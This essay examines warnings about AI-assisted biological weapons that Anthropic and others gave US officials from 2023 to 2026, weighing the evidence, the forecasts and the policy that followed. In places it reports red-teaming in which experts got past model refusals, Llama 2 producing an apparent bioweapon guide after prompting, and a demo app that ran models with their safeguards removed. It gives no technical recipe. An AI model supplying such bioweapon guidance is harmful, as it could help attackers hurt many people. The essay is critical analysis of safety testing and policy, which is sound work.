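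Sharing evidence privately can get a warning to people who can act on it, but it isn't a good way to check whether the warning is right. Most senators can't tell whether a virology question is difficult or whether a grader was too generous. The research institutes were better placed to object, but Amodei didn't name them. People can also find a result disquieting, as he said everyone at the briefings did, and still think the forecast based on it is too confident.

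Anthropic did ask for more outside scrutiny. Amodei told the Senate that it would be natural for governments and third parties to lead this kind of testing. In its post, the company called for new, impartial organisations that could test models for national security risks and handle sensitive information safely. Until such organisations existed, policymakers had to either trust Anthropic's summary or ignore it.

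### What the study left untested

The study had no comparison group, so it couldn't measure uplift. Suppose the model answered a question correctly 60% of the time. The model would be a serious concern if a person with a search engine almost always failed, but it would only save some time if that person could match its score in an hour.

Casagrande acknowledged in writing that the red-teaming alone could not show whether the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a model was a better source of it than a search engine or even a library. He called the lack of sufficiently large comparisons "a major shortcoming of our work so far". Gryphon had helped the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, with a small planning study that did compare groups, but Casagrande considered its results preliminary because so few teams took part.

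Anthropic made similar admissions, though Amodei included few of them in his testimony. In its post, Anthropic called the missing comparison with search engines "a very important experiment". In the September policy, it acknowledged "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer" of the problem, including which kinds of attack to worry about, how large an increase in risk would matter and how to test for it. It also suggested that future red-teaming might include controlled experiments comparing people with and without access to a model.

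The study also measured the models' answers, not what people could do with them. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a review of the public research, pointed out that getting information is usually an early stage of an attack. The reviewers knew of no experiment on how better access to information affects the later stages. They found the research as a whole immature and often not very transparent about its methods. Anthropic's study fits that description. It tested whether models could fill gaps in knowledge, and provided almost no evidence for Amodei's further claim that this could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large attack.

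In 2023, Amodei had only the expert red-teaming, but Anthropic later changed its methods in ways that addressed some of these problems. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) accepted that quiz scores are not enough and that researchers should compare AI with the internet. It described studies in which participants had up to two days to write a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts then graded the plans. Anthropic called even these studies "imperfect proxies" for real situations, which also depend on tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence.

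The study could also have underestimated the model's knowledge. In the September policy, Anthropic noted that nobody could reliably establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, and that a model trained to be harmless might refuse questions it could answer. The experts had learned how to get past refusals, but 150 hours is not much time to explore every stage of a complicated process. With better questions, they might have gotten correct answers in some cases where the model was wrong.

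A separate team could resolve such doubts by repeating the work, but few organisations had the expertise. Peppin and colleagues listed four prominent studies of language models and biological attacks, and Gryphon had been involved in three of them, including one by OpenAI and a later one by Anthropic. There is no clear sign that Gryphon pushed results towards alarm, since RAND and OpenAI both found no statistically significant uplift. But if the firm misjudged which knowledge is hardest to get, the same mistake could have affected several studies that looked independent.

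## Who else brought private findings to officials, and what did they predict?

Anthropic's findings reached the White House before Amodei took them to the Senate. Over the next two and a half years, others brought officials their own warnings, and a few told officials to worry less. Most didn't say when they expected their predictions to come true, and several gave no evidence that outsiders could check.

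### A box of test tubes

In spring 2023 Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific, the firm that tested Anthropic's model, took a box of test tubes to a briefing for US officials. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), the dozen tubes held ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly, and the recipe came from a chatbot. Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, told the officials that chatbots could help terrorists choose an agent and obtain the materials.

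*Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024), a post on a chemist's blog, quotes more of the Bloomberg story. Anthropic let Casagrande tell the government whatever he had found. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, bought the synthetic DNA for a pathogen that Anthropic's chatbot Claude had suggested, and Claude also gave tips on buying it. Casagrande also warned that AI would soon be able to devise pathogens worse than the existing ones, but the story gives no date. The meeting may have been one of the briefings that Amodei mentioned to the senators.

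The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) gives a different, later account, in which the chatbot is OpenAI's ChatGPT and Esvelt packed the box himself before a colleague took it to the White House. Esvelt and Casagrande may have used both chatbots. Without seeing the conversations, outsiders can't tell what each chatbot contributed or how much the two experts already knew.

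It is also unclear what the box proved. Nothing in it was infectious, and the demonstration did not test the laboratory skill needed to turn DNA into a working virus. A supplier would have little reason to question an order from an MIT genetic engineer. The purchase does suggest that such materials were too easy to buy, but that would have been true without a chatbot's help.

Chemjobber wrote that Casagrande might as well have brought "a raw steak or a strawberry plant", and that university libraries were probably a much better source for a would-be attacker. The comparison goes too far, because obtaining materials is a real obstacle. But the objection about laboratory work is sound, and few officials could have judged from a box of tubes how much of that work remained.

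Anthropic later made a similar objection when Esvelt showed The New York Times other conversations in which chatbots gave him dangerous-looking answers. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at the company, replied that there was "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need to act. That is a fair standard, and the 2023 demonstration didn't meet it either.

### Casagrande's one-year forecast

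In his written statement to the Senate's closed forum on 6 December 2023, Casagrande made a forecast with a nearer date than Amodei's. His most cautious version was that mistakes and invented answers would be "less likely to plague" the next generation of models, which might arrive in 2024. He also thought that if Gryphon had done its study a year later, models that could "truly aid misuse might already be available". His boldest version came from the planning study that Gryphon had helped RAND run.

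In that study, teams with similar training planned a biological attack on paper, some with a leading language model and some with only the internet. Casagrande reported that the teams with a model planned the operational side significantly better, but that the scientific side did not differ significantly. He offered two explanations for the second result. One was that models made too many errors to support a multi-step scientific project, and he wrote that "unless prevented, next year's models will not have this shortcoming". The other was that many of the researchers were new to language models and used them badly. If so, uplift could grow as people got used to chatbots, even if the models stopped improving.

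The results RAND later published were less alarming, with no statistically significant uplift. Both accounts could be accurate if the difference appeared in one part of the plans but not in the overall scores. But scoring two parts separately raises the chance that at least one shows a significant difference through luck alone, from 5% at the usual standard to nearly 10% if the two scores are independent. Casagrande called the finding preliminary, but a senator who read only his statement would still have been more worried than someone who waited for the published results.

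The models released in 2024 fit Casagrande's cautious wording better than his bold wording. OpenAI announced its o1 model that September, and a few days later William Saunders, a former employee, told the Senate that it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Casagrande expected that sort of progress, but it doesn't show that errors had stopped being a serious problem, because an expert can catch mistakes that would stop a beginner. In October 2024 Anthropic still considered the uplift over existing tools relatively small.

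A clearer change came in 2025, when Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4 model could significantly improve novices' ability to plan bioweapons production. According to War on the Rocks (2026), this triggered the company's highest security protocols for the first time. If that is roughly what Casagrande meant by models without the shortcoming, he predicted it some months too early, which is a small error. A better test would be to put Gryphon's original questions to the models of 2024 and count the errors, but the questions are private.

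Casagrande and Amodei seem to have relied largely on the same tests. Casagrande's boldest wording pointed to 2024, while Amodei's written testimony pointed to some time between July 2025 and July 2026, seven to nineteen months after the end of 2024. The tests evidently left a lot of room for judgement about timing.

### Early warnings without a test

Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, raised the subject in Congress three times in early 2023. He had worked on the White House National Security Council and directed the US intelligence community's advanced research agency. On 28 February he told the House intelligence committee about two threats to national security, synthetic biology and AI (*RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, 2023).

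Eight days later, Matheny connected AI and biological weapons before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023) listed "the design of advanced biological weapons" among the dangers for which the country was unprepared, along with new cyber weapons and large-scale disinformation. He asked for more spending on biodefence because AI might help someone design pathogens "much more destructive than those found in nature".

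Amodei mainly worried that models would give many more people the expertise to make a weapon, whereas Matheny worried about weapons worse than any that exist. A model could be good at explaining known laboratory methods but very bad at designing a new virus, so evidence for one warning isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

On 19 April he told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that the use of AI to help develop cyber weapons and bioweapons "for which we don't have reliable defenses" kept him up at night, according to RAND's overview, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He thought the models would most likely be stolen from the United States or built with American technology. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) quotes him linking the danger to "some of these large models" at the same hearing.

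Matheny's March statement cited no test of an AI model's biological abilities and gave no date for the danger, so outsiders could assess his reasoning but had no finding to check. He did point out that the expertise needed to assess these technologies is concentrated in private companies, a problem senators would soon face.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was equally general when he spoke at the UN Security Council's first debate on AI on 18 July 2023, one week before Amodei's hearing. According to the official record, the Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Clark said that a system that helps people understand biology "may also be one that can be used to create biological weapons". He didn't mention Anthropic's biology tests or name a year, although the company described six months of such work eight days later. A diplomatic meeting may have seemed the wrong place for such detail.

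Clark told the Council that there were no standards, or even best practices, for testing the most capable systems for misuse. As a result, companies "enjoy an information advantage when dealing with Governments". He wanted governments to develop the ability to evaluate models themselves, which would also have let them check Anthropic's claims.

### The argument over Llama 2

Participants openly disagreed about evidence at the first of the Senate's closed forums, in September 2023. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticises the technology industry, told the senators that engineers working with him had got a detailed guide to making a biological weapon from Llama 2, an open model from Meta, after some prompting. The Center for Humane Technology's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023) confirms that Harris criticised the model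 in front of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, but includes no transcript.

Accounts of Zuckerberg's reply differ. Two senators who were present told a reporter that Zuckerberg said anyone looking for such a guide could find one on YouTube. Harris answered that no such guides came up there, and that Llama 2 gave more detail anyway. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims* relays a version from Politico in which Zuckerberg found the same information with a simple Google search and people laughed. The YouTube version is somewhat better evidence, because it comes from people in the room and Benzinga says it produced its article partly with AI software.

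Harris and Zuckerberg were arguing about uplift, or how much the model helped beyond what someone could find without it, but neither had measured it. Harris would have needed that comparison, and an expert to confirm that the model's instructions were correct. A quick search during a meeting can show that information on a subject exists, but not that it is accurate, complete or as easy to follow as the model's answer. Harris's claim, at least in its strongest form, is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's testimony two months earlier that models were still unreliable on the difficult steps. Llama 2 probably gave Harris's engineers instructions that looked plausible but would not have worked.

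One attendee recalled that the meeting moved on to the next speaker without the senators asking for the transcript, which they could have sent to a government laboratory for a confidential opinion.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence a more reassuring view on 19 September, six days after the forum. Senator Martin Heinrich asked him whether Meta's safety team, or any developer's, could really understand the risks of releasing a model. LeCun replied that open language models had been available for three years and "the harm has not materialized so far", according to the committee's printed record, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He said a separate group at Meta had spent thousands of hours trying to make Llama 2 produce dangerous or toxic content, and that Meta had then fixed the problems. He also said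 current systems were "very far from having human intelligence".

In that answer, LeCun was talking about harm from open models in general, not biology, and he didn't predict whether or when the danger would arrive. His evidence was no easier to check than Amodei's. Meta's "thousands of hours" of testing covered every kind of bad output, so the figure isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 150 hours with biosecurity experts. LeCun didn't tell the senators how much of the time went on biology or what the testers found.

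Three years without a serious biological attack is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If open models created a 5% chance of such an attack each year, the chance of seeing none in three years would still be about 86%. The models in those years were also much less capable than the ones that worried Amodei. LeCun's point about human intelligence doesn't settle much either, because a model could be poor at most of what people do and still be good at explaining why a laboratory procedure failed.

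### Evidence at second hand

Tom Inglesby, a doctor who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, relied on other people's private evidence, writing that early technical studies "that I've been briefed on are quite worrying". Inglesby (2023), in *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, told a Senate health subcommittee on 8 November that AI could "now or in the foreseeable future" help someone bring back a dangerous extinct virus, misuse one that exists only in laboratories, or create something entirely new that could start a pandemic.

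Inglesby attributed these studies only to "nongovernmental research teams", without naming the teams or explaining their methods. Readers can't tell whether the studies compared people with and without a model, or whether experts were just impressed by its answers. He called the evidence preliminary and asked for more research. But no one can score a forecast of "now or in the foreseeable future", because it sets no deadline.

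One of his recommendations would have helped with the problem of private evidence by giving legislators someone other than the company to ask. He wanted Congress to require developers to test models with significant potential for misuse. A government agency would also audit the models and tell Congress what new powers the agency needed to act when a model failed.

Saunders, the former OpenAI employee, appeared on 17 September 2024 before the same Senate subcommittee that had heard Amodei. In the transcript that Hendrix published, he calls o1 "the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk". That is hard to reconcile with Casagrande's written statement to senators nine months earlier that leading models could already provide useful information at every stage of making a weapon. The two were probably applying different standards. A team of experts might find worrying answers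 in a model long before its developer concludes that the model helps anyone plan an attack.

Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024, seven months before it announced o1, so he presumably learned about the model's biological abilities from the company's public statements. His inside knowledge was about security. He testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. A thief could then use a stolen model for biological weapons work without the company's monitoring. Outsiders could not verify his account at the time, though OpenAI or the other employees could have disputed it.

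Saunders also thought it "plausible" that someone could build artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, in as little as three years, or by September 2027. He listed help with creating novel biological weapons among the harms it might cause. The September 2027 date has not arrived yet, and if it passes without such a system, that would not disprove his claim, because he said only that the prospect was plausible.

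Senator Hawley thought the witnesses that day deserved particular attention because they didn't have quite the same vested interest as company executives. That was a reasonable point, but claims are no easier to check when the people making them have no financial interest.

### Demonstrations and published tests

Private demonstrations continued after the models had improved. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that demonstrates AI's abilities and dangers, built an app in which models without their safeguards appeared to give instructions for biological weapons and to clarify any step when the user clicked a button. He showed it about two dozen times to lawmakers' offices and security officials, according to *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*. The reporter who watched it acknowledged not being a biologist and having no way to confirm the output. Most of the officials who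 saw it must have been in the same position. Non-specialists can see that the answers are fluent and detailed, but they can't easily tell whether they are correct.

The app ran on older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newest models may have been able to give more information than the app did, but they may also have refused more often. Hansen's main concern was closer to Amodei's than to Matheny's. He told News From The States that people were more likely to use AI to learn about existing viruses and toxins than to create new ones.

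Jassi Pannu, a colleague of Inglesby's at Johns Hopkins, took a different approach with a House subcommittee on 17 December 2025. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Pannu (2025) cited papers and benchmarks for her claims about AI's abilities, so members' staff could check them. She reported that some models outperformed expert virologists on a test of virology knowledge, but that models did not yet beat experts on a broad academic exam and still needed significant development before they could do computational biology on their own. Her summary is more credible because it includes the models' weaknesses.

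She predicted only that AI "may play an increasing role" in serious biological risks "in the coming years". That is almost as hard to score as Inglesby's forecast, though readers could examine the evidence and decide how worried to be. The subcommittee still couldn't learn from published benchmarks how much models help an attacker. Pannu explained that AI companies run their own tests of uplift and may share the results with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but that no federal law requires them to do so. On that question, the one most relevant to Amodei's forecast, legislators in late 2025 still depended largely on what companies chose to disclose.

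### Counting the warnings

Several of the experts on this list were drawing on the same work, so their warnings were not all independent. Gryphon's results probably informed Amodei's testimony and both of Casagrande's presentations. Inglesby's footnotes cite a news report of Amodei's hearing and Anthropic's post about its tests, though the studies that worried him may have been separate.

Testimony from several witnesses can be much stronger evidence if they describe independent studies than if they all describe the same one. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 4, and that a sound study should triple those odds. If three witnesses bring three independent studies, the odds rise to 27 to 4, or about 87%. If all three describe one study, the odds rise only to 3 to 4, or about 43%. A second expert who has read the same results adds some evidence,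 since the first may have misread them, but much less than a second set of tests would. When witnesses didn't name their studies, senators couldn't easily tell whether they were hearing about several studies or one.

| Speaker and date | Audience | Private evidence | Dated prediction | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, February to April 2023 | House and Senate committees | None cited in his March statement | None | His reasoning |
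| Casagrande, spring 2023 | White House officials | Tests of chatbots; box of DNA | None reported | Press accounts, which conflict |
| Clark, July 2023 | UN Security Council | None cited | None | His reasoning |
| Harris, September 2023 | Closed Senate forum | Trial of Llama 2 | None reported | Llama 2 itself, but not his transcript |
| Zuckerberg, September 2023 | Same forum | None; pointed to the open internet | None reported | Whether such guides exist online and are accurate |
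| LeCun, September 2023 | Senate Intelligence Committee | Meta's red-teaming of Llama 2 | None | The public record of harm, but not Meta's results |
| Inglesby, November 2023 | Senate health subcommittee | Unnamed studies | "Now or in the foreseeable future" | His published references, but not the studies |
| Casagrande, December 2023 | Closed Senate forum | Gryphon's tests; preview of RAND's study | Models of 2024 would overcome the errors, unless prevented | RAND's later results, but not Gryphon's questions or scores |
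| Saunders, September 2024 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Inside knowledge of OpenAI's security | General AI plausible by September 2027 | OpenAI's public statements on o1 |
| Hansen, around 2025 | Lawmakers' offices and security officials | Live demonstration | None reported | Very little without the output and a biologist |
| Pannu, December 2025 | House Energy and Commerce subcommittee | None; cited published work | "In the coming years" | The papers and benchmarks she cited |

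## How did legislators, officials and critics receive the warnings?

Blumenthal accepted Amodei's forecast before Amodei spoke at the hearing. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record, he opened by telling the witnesses that "a number of" them put the worst biological dangers two years away, and he praised their written testimony as "objective, fact-based". Amodei had written two to three years. Blumenthal added that the wait "may be shorter" because the number of chips, their speed and the effectiveness of algorithms were all growing so quickly. But Amodei had already included those three trends in his estimate, so Blumenthal was counting them twice.

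### What the senators asked

Blumenthal also confused Amodei's forecast, which was about people misusing AI, with a different danger. He asked the witnesses about "superhuman AI" that could develop a pandemic virus on its own, and said they all seemed to agree that it was perhaps a couple of years away. Amodei replied that truly autonomous systems would probably take longer, and Bengio said they could take a few years or a couple of decades. The distinction affects what Congress should do, because checking who uses a model might stop a terrorist but would do little about a system acting by itself.

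The private conversation about Anthropic's testing came up near the end. Blumenthal contrasted Anthropic's biosecurity experts with the company that had used graduate students, and asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed a high level of expertise, but cared more that the rules could change when a trusted test turned out to be a bad one. Blumenthal took the contrast as proof that voluntary commitments were not enough. He didn't ask what Anthropic's tests had found.

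Hawley was more interested in who controlled the technology. He got Amodei to confirm that Google had invested roughly $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10%, and pressed him on whether Google would build Anthropic's chatbot into its search engine. Later he asked where AI chips came from and what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to the supply. Amodei again used his forecast to argue for urgency, saying that new American chip factories would take perhaps five to seven years, while the "very scary applications" were two to three years off. Hawley then brought up the low-paid contractors in Kenya who had screened violent and sexual material for ChatGPT.

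Hawley drew out Amodei's most specific dates but didn't follow up on them. He thanked the witnesses, then asked whether AI companies should pay people for their personal data.

No senator asked on the record for the data behind the forecast. The closest question came from Senator Amy Klobuchar, who asked Russell why researchers needed access to social media companies' data. According to the transcript Hendrix published, Russell answered that the companies know what their systems do to the public while governments and researchers don't. He had spent three years negotiating with one large platform before it backed out. Nobody raised the same concern about the unpublished study that Amodei had just described.

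Blumenthal had allowed two weeks for written questions, but the contents page of the printed record lists none. The only extra document is a newspaper article about the Kenyan workers, which Hawley submitted. Senators may still have asked questions in private, since Amodei had offered them a fuller briefing. The public can't check whether they did, or whether every official Anthropic had briefed found the results "disquieting", as Amodei stated.

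The senators' summaries suggest that they most wanted voters to hear about issues other than biology. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, opens with Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and offshored jobs. The first topic in *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, is election security.

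### How reporters told it

Journalists gave biology much more prominence. Bartz's Reuters article, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, reported that AI could help unskilled people develop biological weapons. Senators from both parties were alarmed about AI, but it was mostly Amodei and Blumenthal who focused on biological attack. Fox News quoted the forecast at length, while Bloomberg News' *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) gave it a sentence or two.

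| Report | Two to three years | "Incompletely and unreliably" | Wording of the risk | Guardrail condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz | Missing | Missing | "Medium-term" risk | Missing |
| Fox News | Included | Included | "Substantial risk" | Missing |
| Bloomberg News | Missing | Missing | "Possibility" | Missing |

All three reports left out the guardrail condition, as did The Washington Times. This was mostly Amodei's doing, because he left it out of his opening statement, and reporters would have noticed only by comparing the speech with his written testimony. All three did keep some wording that expressed uncertainty. The Reuters account of the tests had a more serious omission. It reported that AI tools could fill in some of the difficult steps, but not that they did so unreliably. That unreliability was the main reason to think the danger lay in the future. Bartz did report Amodei's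 view that AI could not yet help to build a weapon.

Reuters also joined two of Amodei's sentences. He had described a substantial risk of AI filling in the missing pieces, "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks", and then said that Anthropic saw a grave threat to national security. In the Reuters quotation, the threat arises "by enabling many more actors", and Reuters left out the words "substantial risk". This small change makes his forecast sound more like a description of the present.

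### From warning to policy

Much policy followed the warnings, but very little of it can be traced to Amodei's testimony. Senators Ed Markey and Ted Budd had announced two bills on AI and biosecurity a week before he spoke. The British government had announced its AI safety summit in June, and the summit's November declaration named biotechnology as an area of special concern but cited no study or witness. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing system for advanced AI in September 2023. The testimony may have strengthened Blumenthal's case, but he had already raised licensing in his opening statement at the July hearing, before Amodei testified.

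President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, is the most important example of how officials received the warnings. *Bio x AI*, by Alexanian, Moulange and colleagues, describes protection against AI-engineered biological materials as one of the order's key priorities. One section led the White House science office to release, in April 2024, a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. According to NTI's *Public Comment Response to RFI*, the framework required federally funded laboratories to buy only from suppliers that screen for dangerous sequences. Other sections required companies developing powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government.

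The best-documented influence on the order came from RAND. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, that Matheny had openly acknowledged helping the White House with the draft (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). RAND later described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" drafts, especially for section 4, which contains the reporting rules and the DNA provision. Cruz also noted that the order included all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. RAND may have persuaded the White House, or the official may have been recommending ideas already in a draft that RAND was helping to write.

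Cruz was not a neutral investigator, and the RAND connection doesn't establish his main charge, that the administration wanted to use AI rules to censor Americans. But the letter does point to a possible route from Anthropic to the order, since Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees the company. Cruz offered no evidence that Matheny passed on Anthropic's biology results, and Matheny had himself warned Congress before Amodei testified.

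Bloomberg Law reported that Casagrande took a box of test tubes to the White House. This plausibly influenced policy too, because some months later the same White House ordered a screening framework for purchases of synthetic DNA. But the framework built on voluntary commitments that NTI calls longstanding, so officials didn't need a chatbot demonstration to think of it. The demonstration could have moved screening up the agenda, but outsiders can't know whether it did without testimony from the officials in the room.

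California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against harms that included mass-casualty biological weapons. Anthropic asked for amendments and later told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it that September. A month later, Anthropic recalled its 2023 warning in a post arguing for targeted regulation. The company was using the warning to seek laws, but that doesn't show that the warning changed any legislator's vote.

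### Revocation and return

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but one of its biological provisions partly survived because a later Trump order renewed the link between federal research funding and DNA screening. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* says that the administration's 2025 plan also called for ways to enforce the screening rule instead of relying on buyers' word that they comply. The Center, which Tom Inglesby directs, had made enforcement one of its main recommendations.

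The administration was slower to carry the policy out. Trump told officials to revise the screening framework by August 2025, but a year after that deadline they still hadn't published a new version, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*. The White House called the Biden version inadequate and technically limited. The White House biosecurity team, which had as many as 30 people under Biden, shrank until at times nobody there worked solely on biosecurity. The remaining work fell to a changing group that included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer from RAND. These staff losses are hard to reconcile with the idea that the 2023 warnings had convinced the government a serious danger was due by 2026.

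Interest returned in 2026, mainly because of hacking. The Philadelphia Inquirer dates the change to that spring, when new models proved able to break into computer networks and officials began to favour oversight of a kind they had rejected before. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, describes the order that Trump signed on 2 June as a voluntary, classified review of new models, which focuses on cybersecurity and does not cover biological risks.

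By August, officials seemed to be paying more attention to biology. One sign was a series of briefings on biological risks between OpenAI, the White House and half a dozen agencies. OpenAI had also briefed the administration in 2025, when it judged that its models were close to its own "High" threshold in biology, and had hosted more than 50 government experts at a summit that July. These newer briefings are a more likely cause of the renewed interest than anything Amodei said three years earlier. They were also private, so the public again does not know what evidence officials saw.

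Amodei appealed to Congress again in June 2026, in a letter with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. They asked for a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen both orders and customers. They warned of a "real possibility" that the knowledge barriers protecting people from biological weapons would "meaningfully erode", repeating the 2023 argument without predicting when this would happen. The proposed remedy also fit the warning better, because screening helps whether an attacker learned the biology from a chatbot, a textbook or a university. Screening was still not compulsory across the private market, and the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, described the safeguards on advanced models as mostly voluntary too.

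### The complaint about evidence

The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn published the most thorough early criticism, an essay called *Propaganda or Science*, in late 2023. 1a3orn followed every citation about biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which argued that some powerful models would be too dangerous to release openly. The blogger checked whether the cited work showed that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that lacking this information is a real obstacle to making a weapon.

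1a3orn thought Anthropic's statements were the best evidence in the set but still poor, because they rested on "data that no one outside of Anthropic can even see". That is slightly too strong, since the outside experts who ran the tests had seen results and Anthropic had briefed some officials. But 1a3orn also asked excellent specific questions, including whether "internet access" included textbooks and academic journals, whether the experts had spent 150 hours searching the internet as well as 150 hours questioning the model, and what Anthropic meant when it called the effect "small". Anthropic had already admitted that it lacked the comparison with search engines, so the two agreed on that fact but disagreed about whether a warning to Congress should have waited for the comparison.

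The essay also shows how one private finding can look like several public ones. The policy paper cited Anthropic's blog post and, separately, a Washington Post article about Amodei's testimony, but both led back to the same unpublished study. The paper also presented the study as having found "significant potential for biosecurity risk" in Claude 2, although Anthropic had judged the effects of current models to be small.

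Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made the search engine objection more bluntly. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (2023), Politico quoted her as saying that the findings of a study suggesting chatbots could speed up work on biological weapons were "stuff that you can literally Google". The study was published, so anyone could check whether she was right. Her objection is harder to apply to Anthropic's tests, because Amodei's claim was specifically about knowledge that Google doesn't provide. He may have been right, but he was asking the senators to take his word on the point that Raji and 1a3orn doubted.

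Some legislators also worried about standards of evidence. In 2023, three Democrats and three Republicans on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST, the agency setting up the government's new AI Safety Institute, about how it would fund AI safety research (*Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, Office of Representative Valerie Foushee, 2023). Their concern was with the field in general, not Anthropic in particular. A year later, Peppin and colleagues concluded that popular concerns about AI and biological risk were "not supported by the available scientific evidence". They limited that conclusion to the studies and models that existed at the time, so Amodei could still have been right about later models.

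Several of the people criticised also defended themselves by saying that their warnings were about future models. The nonprofit SecureBio had contributed to *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access...*, a paper about an open model whose safeguards had been removed. One reader called it scaremongering, arguing that the model was useful only to someone who could already recognise its mistakes. An author replied that the paper's central claim was not about the open models of the day. This is a reasonable reply, and Amodei could have given it too. But an experiment on a 2023 model without a comparison group can't show how much a 2026 model will help, so saying that the claim is about future models avoids the criticism without adding any evidence for the claim.

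### The defence of secrecy

A SecureBio employee replied to 1a3orn in the comments on *Propaganda or Science*. The employee wrote that people who work on biological risk often have evidence they think would be dangerous to share, such as a realistic way for an amateur to recreate a historical pandemic virus. Their public arguments can therefore look weak, the employee said, because they leave out the examples that persuaded them. The employee also admitted that if someone has misunderstood a secret example, nobody else can catch the mistake.

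The blogger 1a3orn accepted the problem but not the conclusion, replying that an organisation that wants laws passed based on secret information should be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, funding and freedom from bias. It should say in advance what findings would count against it, and should pay trusted opponents to examine the evidence. The last proposal is the most useful in the exchange because it answers the objection that disclosure is dangerous. Anthropic could have shown its questions to two or three sceptical virologists under a confidentiality agreement and let them tell the Senate whether they agreed with the forecast. Their endorsement would have been much more convincing than an unnamed official's concern.

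### Who stood to gain

The critics' other main charge was self-interest. Researchers told Politico that the technology industry's donors were using fears of catastrophe to promote rules that would restrict AI and protect the leading firms from competition. Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a funder set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It was closely associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy paid for AI and biosecurity staff in congressional offices, including those of all three senators whom Schumer had asked to work on AI. It had also given RAND more than $15 million that year. One anonymous researcher complained that Washington had skipped the research into whether there was any risk at all.

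Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that data on catastrophes is always limited because they haven't happened yet, and that people had called the group's pandemic work speculative before COVID-19. He acknowledged real disagreement among experts. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, said that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pushed staff towards catastrophic risks to win grants. The Center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats began long before Open Philanthropy's first grant, in 2016. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, later defended himself against similar suspicions in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. He wrote that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

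Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic made the suspicion easier to understand. In 2025 he moved the stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

Amodei had an obvious interest in the matter. At the hearing he warned that open models were on "a very dangerous path", because a company that releases one can't monitor its use, change it or cut off a bad user. Anthropic sold access to closed models, over which it kept those controls. In his favour, he wanted mandatory safety tests that would apply to Anthropic too, and he saw room for small and medium-sized open models. But a rich company can afford compulsory testing more easily than a new competitor can, so his support for it doesn't settle whether he was acting out of self-interest. Meta's leaders, who played down the danger, had just as clear an interest in open models.

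A warning from a witness who stands to gain should be given less weight, not ignored. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, and that a company which gains from regulation would warn Congress 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the warning should raise the senator's estimate to only about 27%. If a disinterested laboratory were just as likely to warn of a real danger but would issue a false warning only 10% of the time, its warning should raise the estimate to about 69%. The company's motive doesn't affect whether its forecast is true, but it makes independent checking much more valuable.

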